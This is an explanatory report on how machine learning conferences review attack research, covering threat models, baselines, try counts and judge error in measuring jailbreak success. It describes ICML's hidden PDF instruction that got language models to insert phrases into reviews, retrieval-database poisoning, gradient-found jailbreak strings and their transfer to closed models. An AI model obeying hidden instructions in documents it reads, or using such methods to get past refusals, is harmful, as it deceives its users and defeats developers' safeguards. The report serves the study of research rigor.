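# How machine learning conference review affects the rigor and risk discussion of attack research

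## How a conference reviews a paper that presents an attack

Attack research in machine learning is the study of ways to make AI models fail or misbehave. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, such as altering a few pixels of a photograph, so that a model misreads it. A poisoning attack plants bad examples in a model's training data. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Red teaming is the broader practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail, by hand or automatically. An attack paper is one whose main contribution is a method for making models fail or misbehave.

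Most attack papers appear at three large machine learning conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Others go to conferences on language processing or computer security. Machine learning conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. Volunteer researchers review each submission, and a committee decides what to publish. For many attacks, this review is the first time outsiders are responsible for asking whether the method works as described and whether its authors have considered who else might use it.

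### A harmless example

In 2026 ICML itself used a mild attack on chatbots to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models. It had banned some reviewers from using the models and allowed others only limited help from them. According to Mao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, the conference added a machine-readable watermark to the submitted PDFs that instructed any language model reading the file to put specific phrases into the review. A person then checked each suspicious review. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken rules they had agreed to.

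If a researcher wrote this trick up as an attack paper, the paper would need a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Here the attacker wants a phrase to appear in a review, controls the PDF, does not know which chatbot the reviewer uses, and spends almost nothing. The attack success rate would be the share of attempts in which the phrase appears. The judge, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, would probably be a text search followed by a human check. A baseline would be an older way of hiding an instruction in a document, tested on the same chatbots for comparison. If a chatbot's developer began to strip hidden text from files and the researcher redesigned the watermark to get past that defence, the new version would be an adaptive attack.

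A good reviewer of this imaginary paper would notice that the attack's success rate can't be calculated from the 506 violators, because nobody knows how many other reviewers gave a PDF to a chatbot and got back a review without the phrase, or spotted the phrase and deleted it.

Hiding text that a chatbot will obey is also dual use, meaning that it can protect or harm. ICML forbids authors to use hidden text to obtain favourable reviews, which it calls prompt injection, and rejects papers that contain it. A researcher who found that a popular chatbot obeyed such text might therefore practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer before publishing so that the developer can fix the problem.

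### From submission to decision at NeurIPS

NeurIPS (2026) sets out its procedure in a handbook for authors, reviewers and chairs. Authors upload one anonymous PDF with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices, and the paper checklist, a form on claims, limitations, reproducibility and ethics. They also choose a contribution type: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. There is no type for attacks, so most attack papers are presumably submitted as general. The conference encourages but does not require authors to supply code, and reviewers need not look at supplementary material, so they can easily miss a mistake that shows only in the judge's code.

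Each reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also lists questions whose answers might change the verdict, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a level of confidence. The form has one field for limitations and possible harm to society and another for ethical problems, but none for the threat model or how the authors measured success. A reviewer who knows attack research will bring these up under quality, but other reviewers may never think of them.

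The area chair, the senior reviewer who leads the discussion of a paper and recommends a decision, then writes an initial meta-review before the authors see any reviews. It tells them what would have to change for the paper to be accepted. Some papers have problems too large for the authors to fix in time, and a few are clear acceptances. For the rest, the chair lists the key questions and should be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer all of them. NeurIPS gives a missing critical baseline and an error in a proof as examples of such questions, and asks chairs to steer authors away from unreasonable demands for more experiments. For an attack paper, the chair decides at this stage whether one reviewer's complaint about a comparison becomes a condition of acceptance.

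The authors then answer the reviews in a rebuttal. Under the NeurIPS 2026 calendar, they received the reviews on 22 July, had until 27 July to post a first response, and could discuss the paper with reviewers and the area chair until 3 August. The handbook set a limit of 10,000 characters per review, but NeurIPS (2026) clarified in its July newsletter that authors could exceed this total by posting several comments. They could report new results in the text of a reply but could not upload a revised paper, and the original submission remained the basis for the recommendation.

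If a jailbreak paper lacked a baseline, its authors had twelve days to run the comparison and post the numbers in a comment. If the committee accepts the paper, NeurIPS expects them to add the comparison to the final version, which can be one page longer. The procedure has no step for reviewers to check that they did.

From 3 to 10 August, the reviewers and the area chair held a discussion that the authors could not see. The area chair then wrote a final meta-review and reviewed the decision with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs. The program chairs, who run the whole process, decided the harder cases, and authors received decisions on 24 September.

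The decision depends on the area chair's judgment as well as the reviewers' scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who fought for papers that reviewers disliked, and often won. Other area chairs found serious problems after the rebuttal that the reviewers had missed, so the conference rejected papers with high ratings. Authors could not respond to these late objections because another round would have added weeks to the schedule. ICLR likewise expects its area chairs to weigh the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own reading of the paper. An area chair can therefore outweigh several reviewers, whether or not the area chair knows the literature on attacks better than they do.

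Misuse and other ethical concerns are handled through a separate review. At NeurIPS, reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers then comment, the authors may reply, and the ordinary committee takes the exchange into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science. ICML divides these powers in the same way.

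A reviewer who thinks an attack is too dangerous, or its discussion of misuse too thin, can also lower the paper's score without flagging it for ethics review. In the NeurIPS scoring guide, a paper must have "no unaddressed ethical considerations" to earn either of the top two scores, and such considerations are one possible reason for the lowest. Counting flags to find out how often ethics affected a decision will miss these cases.

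### What the public gets to see

An attack can become public even if a conference rejects the paper, because all three conferences let authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before or during review. Reviewers may well be judging a method that anyone can already read. Publishing the review itself is known as open review, and the conferences differ in how much of it they publish.

| Venue | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Version first submitted |
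|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviews, meta-reviews and discussion with the authors | The same, if the authors opt in within two weeks of the decision | Not among the items the handbook lists for publication |
| ICML 2026 | Reviews, meta-reviews, rebuttal and discussion | The same, if the authors choose | Public for accepted papers, a new policy in 2026; for rejected ones, if the authors choose |
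| ICLR 2027 | Reviews and public discussion | The same for every paper, with the authors' names | Stays public alongside later revisions |

ICLR's review process is by far the most public. Everyone can read the reviews as soon as the authors receive them, and anyone with an account can join the discussion under their own name. Authors may revise the paper during the discussion, and the conference compares the new text with the old for the reviewers. If authors withdraw a paper after the submission deadline, it stays online with their names attached, and they cannot delete it. Researchers with a very dangerous attack should know before submitting that it would be public even if ICLR rejected the paper on ethical grounds.

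This openness helps anyone who studies review, because accepted papers alone are a poor guide to what committees do. If nearly every accepted jailbreak paper at a conference includes a threat model, the committee may have rejected the papers without one, or every submission may have had one and the committee paid it no attention. The accepted papers would look the same either way. Rejected papers whose authors volunteered them for publication help only a little, since authors with embarrassing reviews are unlikely to volunteer. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) chose ICLR for *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* because its record of every submission let them avoid survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a process only by the cases that came through it.

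Even the ICLR record is incomplete. OpenReview, the website all three conferences use for reviewing, keeps old versions of papers but displays only the latest version of each review, so a reviewer who raises a score overwrites the earlier one. Kargaran and colleagues could study score changes in 2024 and 2025 only because they had saved the reviews when they were released. Scores from before and after the 2026 discussion period are weak evidence of how reviewers normally respond to authors, because midway through it a malicious user exploited OpenReview to collect and release people's identities (ICLR, 2026).

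### Growth, and the part played by chance

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. It accepted 5,290 (24.5%) of the 2025 submissions. The committee also grew, reaching 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs in 2025. That is about 13 papers per area chair, the same as in 2021, so the worry is more about the chairs' and reviewers' experience and expertise than about their workload. NeurIPS had to recruit more area chairs from among people who nominated themselves, many of them new to the job, and acknowledged that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. Attacks on language models seem to be one of those topics.

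ICLR has started to limit how many papers each author can submit. For 2027, the limit is 20, and only one of those may have no author with the publication record to serve as a reviewer. About 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author on the reviewing committee.

The best measurement of how much a paper's outcome depends on which reviewers it gets comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), written by that year's program chairs, describes the experiment. The program chairs picked 10% of submissions at random and made a second copy of each. They assigned each of these papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between the two copies, with the two area chairs reporting to different senior area chairs.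 Nobody on either committee knew about the duplication. The papers' authors knew and were told to respond to each set of reviews separately. A duplicated paper was accepted if either committee recommended it and the chairs found no fatal flaw.

After early withdrawals and rejections for breaking the submission rules, 882 papers remained. Both committees accepted 99 of them, and they disagreed on whether to accept another 203, or 23.0% of the 882.

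On average, a committee accepted 22.7% of these papers. If each committee had accepted papers at random at that rate *p*, the expected share of disagreements would have been 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that one committee accepts a paper and the other rejects it. With *p* = 0.227, this is 35.1%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often.

The result looks worse for accepted papers, since 50.6% of the two committees' acceptances went to papers that the other committee did not accept. One committee's decision helped predict the other's, but not by much. A paper that one committee accepted had roughly a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 23% for papers in general and 14.9% for papers that one committee rejected.

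The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if the committees are counted as agreeing when they differed only on decisions that area chairs had marked as ones that could go either way. It rises to 26.6%, or 203 out of 764, without the 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The full count of 882 treats those papers as agreement, although no committee finished judging them. Some authors also put less work into answering the harsher set of reviews, which may have increased the disagreement. Greater selectivity would not have helped, since the committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention and had only 3 in common.

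Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the chairs involved why the committees had reached different decisions on 203 papers, and got answers for 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair conceded that the other committee had been right. In some of the genuine disagreements, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work.

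ICLR distinguishes correctness, meaning whether convincing evidence supports a paper's main claims, from significance, which is a matter of taste. Two committees may reasonably disagree about whether another jailbreak is interesting. But if only one of them notices that the judge scoring the attack counts refusals as successes, the other has failed to check the paper properly. The experiment shows that failures of this general kind happen at a good conference.

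The figures cover all subjects at NeurIPS, so the rate for attack papers could be higher or lower. They also predate the conference's latest doubling in size, although growth by itself may not have mattered much. In the first such experiment, in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth as large, the committees disagreed on 25.9% of 166 papers. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack paper is sound, and claims about what reviewers reward have to be based on many papers.

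### Three ways review can change a paper

Whether reviewers deserve credit for the care in a published attack paper depends on when that care was taken. ICLR lists several purposes of review, and three of them affect the content of the literature. The prospect of review gives authors a reason to make their work solid before anyone sees it, committees select the work that merits attention, and reviewers point out shortcomings that authors can then fix.

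If authors write for the reviewers they expect, the effect should be visible in first submissions. The natural test is to compare papers submitted before and after a conference changes its rules, for example by requiring a passage on misuse, and to set the difference against a similar conference that changed nothing. This requires the papers as first submitted, including those later rejected. The test is imperfect because habits also change for other reasons, such as an influential paper that everyone reads in the same year. It also misses authors who never submitted because the prospect of review put them off, since they don't appear in any conference's records.

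Measuring selection means comparing accepted with rejected papers, again as first submitted. If committees care about strong baselines, papers with them should get in more often than otherwise similar papers without them. But authors who choose good baselines tend to be careful about everything else, and the committee may be responding to that. The reviews help because they show whether reviewers gave the weak comparison as a reason. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. A conference could remind a random half of its committees to check the threat model, then see whether their decisions differed from the other half's. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing every year, so such a trial seems feasible.

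To study how review changes a paper, one could compare the first version with the last and match the changes to reviewers' requests. Kargaran and colleagues caution that one cannot tell whether a revised paper improved because of the rebuttal, the reviews or something else. Authors keep working after they submit, and may test the attack on a newly released model or fix a mistake that a co-author spots. A partial remedy is to compare how often authors add, for example, a human check of the judge when a reviewer has asked for one and when nobody has.

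Published papers alone are not enough to separate these effects. Suppose a conference receives 400 jailbreak papers and accepts 100, and 80 of those 100 include a strong baseline when published. This could have happened in several ways. In the first, 320 of the 400 submissions had a strong baseline because authors expected reviewers to want one, and the committee chose without regard to it. In the second, only 160 submissions had one, and the committee favoured them, accepting 80 of those and 20 of the other 240. In the third, 160 submissions had one and the committee again chose without regard to it, accepting 40 papers with a strong baseline and 60 without, and 40 of those 60 then added one because a reviewer had asked. The result would also be the same if authors had picked up the habit from one another and review had no effect. Distinguishing these cases requires both the rejected papers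 and the first versions, and of the three conferences, only ICLR publishes both for every paper it reviews.

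## Stating the threat model

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what access and resources the attacker has. A method that needs a copy of the model and a day of computing may work nine times in ten and still be useless to someone who can only type into a chat window. Authors specify the attacker in the threat model, and reviewers can then check the paper's other claims against it.

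### What a threat model contains

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, describe the usual threat model as having four elements: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Papers tend to be vaguest about capabilities, so it helps to break that element up. For an attack paper, a complete threat model covers:

- Goal: what the attacker wants to happen. Getting a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse is an easier goal than getting a correct and usable answer.
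- Knowledge: what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and the software around it.
- Access: what the attacker can send, read and alter.
- Queries: how many attempts the attacker gets before the money runs out or the service blocks the account.
- Cost: computing, money, working time and expertise.
- Limits on the input: what the attacker may change. For images this is usually a cap on how far each pixel can move. For a jailbreak it might be a rule that the text must read like ordinary language.
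- Defences: which filters and monitoring are running during the test, and whether the attacker knows about them.

Small differences in access can decide whether an attack is possible. *From Models to Services*, a 2026 survey of attacks on models that companies offer over the internet, describes an attack on a model that searches a database of millions of documents before answering. The attacker plants five texts in the database for each target question and succeeds about 90% of the time. This requires no access to the inside of the model, but the attacker must be able to write to the database. Some jailbreaks require a programming interface that lets the user write the opening words of the model's reply, which people using an ordinary chat window may not be able to do.

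The threat model should also cover the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues point to an attack on the software that resizes images before a model sees them. The resizing turns the image into a different picture, which the model then labels correctly. Researchers who described only the model when proposing a defence would have no reason to consider this attacker.

The effort an attack takes is hard to measure. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, and four teams managed all 70 evasions. The organisers ranked these teams by who had used the fewest queries: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission records and found that the two winners had finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, had finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see what the others did, so the elapsed time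 exaggerates their effort. But they also relied on a great deal of expertise in web pages, which the query count leaves out.

### One result, two attackers

Suppose researchers test a jailbreak on a chatbot whose weights, the numbers that define the model, anyone can download. The method adds a string of text to a harmful request. It finds the string with the help of the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output, and improves it over 500 steps. It works on 90 of 100 test requests. (The figures are invented, but the design is common.)

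The measured result holds for an attacker who has the weights. This attacker can compute gradients, repeat the search for as long as they can pay for the computing, and leave out any filter. The researchers can fairly claim that the model's refusal training fails on most of these requests. They would find it harder to claim that the attack makes anyone more dangerous, because a person with the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing, or download another that never refused. Criminals already have both options. *From Models to Services* cites a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets, whose sellers either used jailbreak prompts on public models or ran uncensored ones.

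An attacker whose only access to a deployed service is 20 queries cannot see its gradients or run a 500-step search on it. How far the result applies then depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker knows that the service runs the same open model, they can run the search on their own copy and send only the finished prompt. In that case, 90% is a reasonable first guess at the success rate, although the company's filters and hidden instructions may lower it.

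If the service runs a closed model, the string has to transfer, meaning it must work on a model other than the one it was made for. In the original evaluation of a well-known attack of this kind, strings found on open models succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the gap shows that an attack's success rate on one model is a poor guide to its success rate on another.

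| Claim | Attacker with the weights | Attacker with 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training to refuse can fail | Survives, for 90 of the 100 requests | Survives for the open model; unknown for a closed one |
| The attack is cheap | Depends on the computing bill for 500 steps | Survives only if the attacker can do the search elsewhere |
| Deployed chatbots are vulnerable | Untested | Needs a test on the service with its filters on |
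| The attack gives people a new way to do harm | Doubtful, since they could retrain the model | Possible, if they can't get an equally capable model that doesn't refuse |

Researchers have designed attacks for someone who can send only a limited number of queries. In these attacks, another language model keeps rewriting the request and usually stops within about twenty queries. A paper that makes claims about such an attacker needs a result obtained under the same limit.

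### What the conferences ask for

Like the NeurIPS review form, NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* do not mention a threat model. Reviewers of general papers assess whether the claims are well supported and the methods are appropriate. The most relevant questions, which would be good ones to ask about an attack, appear only in the guidance for other types of paper. Reviewers of theory papers consider whether the assumptions are appropriate, and reviewers of use-inspired papers consider whether the use case is real or an artificial one that makes for an interesting problem. In NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist*, authors answer whether the abstract and introduction state important assumptions, which ought to include assumptions about the attacker.

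ICML's *2026 Reviewer Instructions* are similar. Under soundness, reviewers consider whether the experiments are well designed and whether any proofs rest on reasonable assumptions. ICML also suggests that a theory paper can be original because it removes a restrictive assumption from earlier work. A reviewer could sensibly give the same credit to an attack that needs less access than earlier attacks, even if its success rate is lower. As of 2024, ICLR's review form had scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, plus free-text fields for strengths, weaknesses and questions, but nothing specific to attacks.

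Security conferences can be more direct. For its 2027 security symposium, one of the four leading security conferences, USENIX tells authors to include a threat model in machine learning papers. It should describe the attackers they envisage, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. Papers on robustness must involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system. A paper on how models cope with random noise would be acceptable at ICML but is out of scope at the symposium, and USENIX rejects out-of-scope papers without full review.

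The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy doesn't seem to have an equivalent instruction, but it publishes a meta-review of up to 500 words with each accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for accepting it and its remaining concerns. Authors can print a reply or revise the paper. A committee member called a shepherd oversees the revision and removes any concerns the authors have addressed. If the committee thought a threat model was far-fetched and the authors didn't change it, readers would find the objection in the PDF, whereas at the machine learning conferences they would have to look up the reviews separately.

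### Threat models in published papers

Apruzzese and colleagues made the most careful count of what authors do, but it covers only security conferences. They searched the 1,549 papers that the four leading conferences published from 2019 to 2021, found 131 that seemed relevant, and kept the 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Two of the researchers independently answered twelve questions about each paper, then compared answers. For the four questions about the threat model, they recorded the weakest attacker the paper considered, which gives authors the benefit of the doubt.

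Of the 88 papers, 64 were mainly about attacks and 24 about defences. About 63% used image data. About 80% tested a model by itself, without the software that would surround it in use, and only 20% experimented on real systems. Twenty-seven percent didn't mention the resources an attack needs. Another 57% measured them in some way, such as by queries or computing time, but often left out human effort. The share that measured resources rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the next two years. The study didn't include rejected papers or first drafts, so it can't show whether reviewers contributed to the rise.

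Apruzzese and colleagues also found that authors use the standard vocabulary inconsistently. A white-box attacker is supposed to know everything about the model, a black-box attacker nothing, and a grey-box attacker something in between. One paper gave its white-box attacker the training data. Another withheld the training data and still called the attacker white-box, and a third described nearly the same attacker as grey-box. A fourth described, in a single sentence, a black-box attacker with no access to the target model but with access to its programming interface. Two attacks with the same label may therefore need quite different resources, and a reader who compares their success rates could easily mistake greater access for a better method.

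They propose dropping labels such as "white-box" and "black-box". Authors would instead state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge, and of which component. They would also specify the type of access, for instance that the attacker can send inputs and read the final answer but cannot write to the training data. This takes a few more words, and a reviewer can ask for it without requiring new experiments.

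These papers predate the boom in chatbot jailbreaks. Recent surveys of attacks on language models focus more on classifying attacks than on counting how many papers state their assumptions, but they suggest that the confusion has carried over. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rates threat severity separately for different ways of deploying a model. It criticizes researchers for giving the same jailbreak idea different names and for releasing much of this work in public repositories without peer review. A conference that demanded better threat models would not influence papers that are never submitted for review. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attack success rates, cites work arguing that rates from different jailbreak papers aren't comparable unless the papers share a threat model.

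### Does the attacker have to be realistic?

For years the standard problem in this field was a small change to an image. The attacker starts with an input *x* that the model *f* labels correctly as *y*, and looks for an altered input *x′* such that

‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

The first condition keeps the change below a limit *ε*, usually set so low that a person would not notice it. The second requires that the model now get the answer wrong.

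In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues objected that researchers were presenting work on adversarial examples as security research without identifying any attacker who would have to follow the rules it assumed. They asked anyone who studies a set of rules as a security matter to give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker to which the rules apply. They would accept a rough outline as the bare minimum.

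The small-change rule seems odd when an attacker is trying to get a banned photograph past a filter. The photograph has to remain recognisable, but it doesn't have to stay within a few shades of an original that nobody else has seen, so the attacker can crop it, blur it or put a border round it.

Apruzzese and colleagues later found phishers doing just this. They went through about 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022 and found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. These included 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones, and the tricks generally had little in common with gradient-based attacks. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule such attacks out. Their method would also miss a highly effective adversarial example, because the detector would have confidently misclassified the page instead of marking it as uncertain.

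*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) makes a related case from the point of view of a company deciding whether to pay for a hardened model. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening. Assume that attacks always fool the ordinary model but never lower the hardened model's accuracy, and that all errors cost the company the same amount. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, and the hardened model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. The two are equal when *z* = *pA*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the extra cost of training it.

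The result therefore depends heavily on *p*, whose value depends on the threat model. Raff and colleagues put it near zero for white-box attacks on an average company, since anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do damage. A person who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. These values are their own judgments. They also accept that an error caused by an attacker, such as a fraudulent loan, can cost far more than an ordinary one, which makes hardening more attractive.

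Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, think reviewers apply a double standard, requiring a defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it but an attack only to beat a model without the protections it would have in practice. Their main example is a paper from the 2023 USENIX conference, in which a nurse or doctor hides improper access to a patient's file by making other requests that mislead a detector. The paper assumes the attacker has white-box access to the detector, though a hospital's IT staff would normally control it.

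With full knowledge of the hospital's access log, the attack succeeds on 77% of the target requests and 100% of the covering ones. With partial knowledge, the figures fall to 70% and 25%. But Eykholt and colleagues calculate that partial knowledge still means knowing of about 24,700 accesses a week, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would know of 140. The comparison is rough, since one patient can generate several accesses and staff can also watch their colleagues, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 170 for the scenario to be realistic. An attacker who recruited someone in IT could also bypass the detector entirely. One paper isn't enough to establish how common the double standard is, though Eykholt and colleagues consider this one typical.

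Researchers have good reasons to keep studying attackers with perfect knowledge. Secrets leak, and a defence that works only because attackers don't know about it may fail once they do. Apruzzese and colleagues agree, despite their interest in real attackers. They think a defence can reasonably assume that attackers can only send queries, but shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance of the defence. They also consider it appropriate for researchers to assume perfect knowledge, and ask only that companies be free to deal with more likely threats first.

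Worst-case experiments can also show how models learn, even when there is no attacker. Small changes fool image models partly because the models rely on patterns that help predict labels in ordinary data but break easily. Hardened models use fewer of these patterns, which helps explain their lower accuracy. Raff and colleagues want more practical threat models for benchmarks but still see separate value in worst-case laboratory ones.

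Much of the dispute is therefore about what authors claim. They hardly need to specify an attacker if they present a small-change attack as a test of what a model has learned, but if they open the paper with self-driving cars and criminals, they take on the burden that Gilmer and colleagues described.

The case for assuming an all-knowing attacker is also stronger for open-weight language models than for the systems Gilmer's group and Raff's had in mind, because anybody can download the weights. Raff and colleagues make a similar exception for software that companies hand to their users. In one of their cases, outsiders took apart an antivirus product and learned how to get malicious files past it. Authors can also err in the other direction, by giving the attacker almost no knowledge or access and then an elaborate method. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that such an attack is unrealistic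 too if something simpler would achieve the same goal.

### When a reviewer objects

A paper can be accepted even when a reviewer raises these doubts before the decision. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared human and AI-written reviews of 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025. One was an attack paper that the committee accepted, although a human reviewer had called its threat model unrealistic because of what it assumed about large platforms such as the BBC, apparently that an attacker could take control of them. Two AI-written reviews, which Jin generated for the study, raised similar objections.

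The paper was accepted despite the human objection. By Jin's coding, area chairs treated no concern about any of the 24 accepted papers as a reason to reject. Jin does not identify the paper, so nobody outside the study can check whether the authors changed the threat model after review. The human reviewers read the submission, but for accepted papers Jin gave the AI systems the final version, and they still objected to the threat model. That suggests the authors had not changed much, but the evidence is weak because the two systems found fault so readily, presenting 36% and 49% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive.

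A reviewer who writes only that a threat model is unrealistic gives the authors little to respond to in a rebuttal. Reviewers are more useful when they name the assumption and the claim that depends on it, and ask for either a result without the assumption or a narrower claim. In the hospital paper, for example, the attacker's knowledge of the log was incomplete but always accurate. A reviewer could have asked for a test in which some of that knowledge was wrong, which seems feasible with the same data and code.

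Reviewers can also be too strict in demanding that defence papers assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unfair to reject a defence paper only because its attacker knows less, if the paper shows that such attackers are likely in practice.

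## Choosing baselines and measuring attack success

Authors usually compare a new attack's success rate with those of older attacks, and readers judge the new method by the gap. A better attack can produce that gap, but so can extra tries, a different version of the model, a lenient judge or a badly run baseline, and the results table will look the same in each case.

### What has to be equal

In a fair comparison, researchers run the new attack and the baseline on the same targets (the requests the model should refuse), against the same model version, and with the same budget. They also have the same judge score the responses.

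In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) think comparisons of jailbreaks are often flawed because the success rates aren't comparable. They give the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, but the first group was followed for two years and the second for three. Those rates wouldn't show that the new treatment is better. For a comparison to be meaningful, the quantities behind the two success rates must be worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Confidence intervals don't help with either condition, because they account for chance and not for systematic error. A precise definition of success isn't enough either, since one could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as a success and measure that perfectly without learning whether the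 jailbreak worked.

Keeping the model the same is hard because companies update models without renaming them. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key to protect and tried to extract it with 16 kinds of attack, making 1,000 attempts on each version. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key 4.63% of the time and another 16.11%. A researcher who tested a baseline on the first and a new attack on the second could report that success had more than tripled, even if the two attacks were identical. Open models vary too, because people often run them in compressed form to save memory. The attacks succeeded 10.04% of the time on one compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 32.33% on a more heavily compressed one.

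The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, can matter even more. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack and the model fixed and added system prompts that were unrelated to safety but gave the model a personality, such as a conscientious one. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama 2 7B, and another's fell from 54% to 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of the same personality varied widely across pairs of model and attack, so authors can't correct for it afterwards. They have to use one system prompt for every attack and print it in the paper.

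### Counting the tries

Many attacks get several tries at each request, and authors count the request as a success if any try works. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Take a new attack that works on 5% of tries and a baseline that works on 8%.

| Tries per request | New attack | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
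| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 56.6% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 98.5% |

The baseline is better in every row. But authors who gave their own method 50 tries and the baseline one, perhaps because the baseline's original paper used one, would report 92% against 8%. Both numbers would be correct, even though the baseline would need only 31 tries to reach 92%.

The formula shows the direction of the error, but it can't correct a published table, because real requests differ in difficulty. If an attack always succeeds on one request in 20 and never on the other 19, its average success rate per try is also 5%, but after 50 tries it has still succeeded on only 5% of requests. An average of 5% per try can therefore mean anything from 5% to 92% over 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, hardly changed the average success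 of a single try except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how success was spread across prompts. This means two set-ups with similar single-try averages can have very different success rates over 50 tries. The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which is false for attacks that adapt after failures. The only safe course is to run the baseline for the full number of tries.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports two comparisons of the same attacks with opposite results. DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction, and the other attack repeatedly rewords the request. On Vicuna, a small open model, the rewording attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When each could draw at most five, DeepInception's success rate was 50 points higher. For the second comparison, the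 researchers also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Attacks allowed the same number of tries can still take different amounts of effort. An attack that uses gradients may compute for hours to find a string and then send it once, while another sends thousands of slightly altered prompts with almost no preparation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks on open models, records queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and it separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample responses to it. Researchers should choose which measure to equalise based on the threat model: queries if the attacker can only use the service, computing if the attacker has the weights.

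Even a finished prompt needs to be tested more than once, because a model can refuse it once and comply the next time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, drew ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from each of 20 open models. They call the average score over the ten responses the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. The average measures how thoroughly a prompt disables refusals, while the highest shows what a persistent user could get. Both are reasonable to report, as long as authors don't compare the best of ten for their own attack with the average for somebody else's. Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove this variation, since some versions of GPT-4 still gave varying answers.

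### What judge error does to a success rate

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests. The judge correctly labels 18 of the 20 successes (90%) but also counts 12 of the 80 failures (15%) as successes. The paper then reports a success rate of 30%, and two in five of its reported successes are false.

In general, with a true rate *T*, a share *s* of successes caught and a share *f* of failures miscounted, the reported rate is

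*R* = *sT* + *f*(1 − *T*).

Authors who have measured *s* and *f* against human labels can calculate *T* = (*R* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), which here gives (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20.

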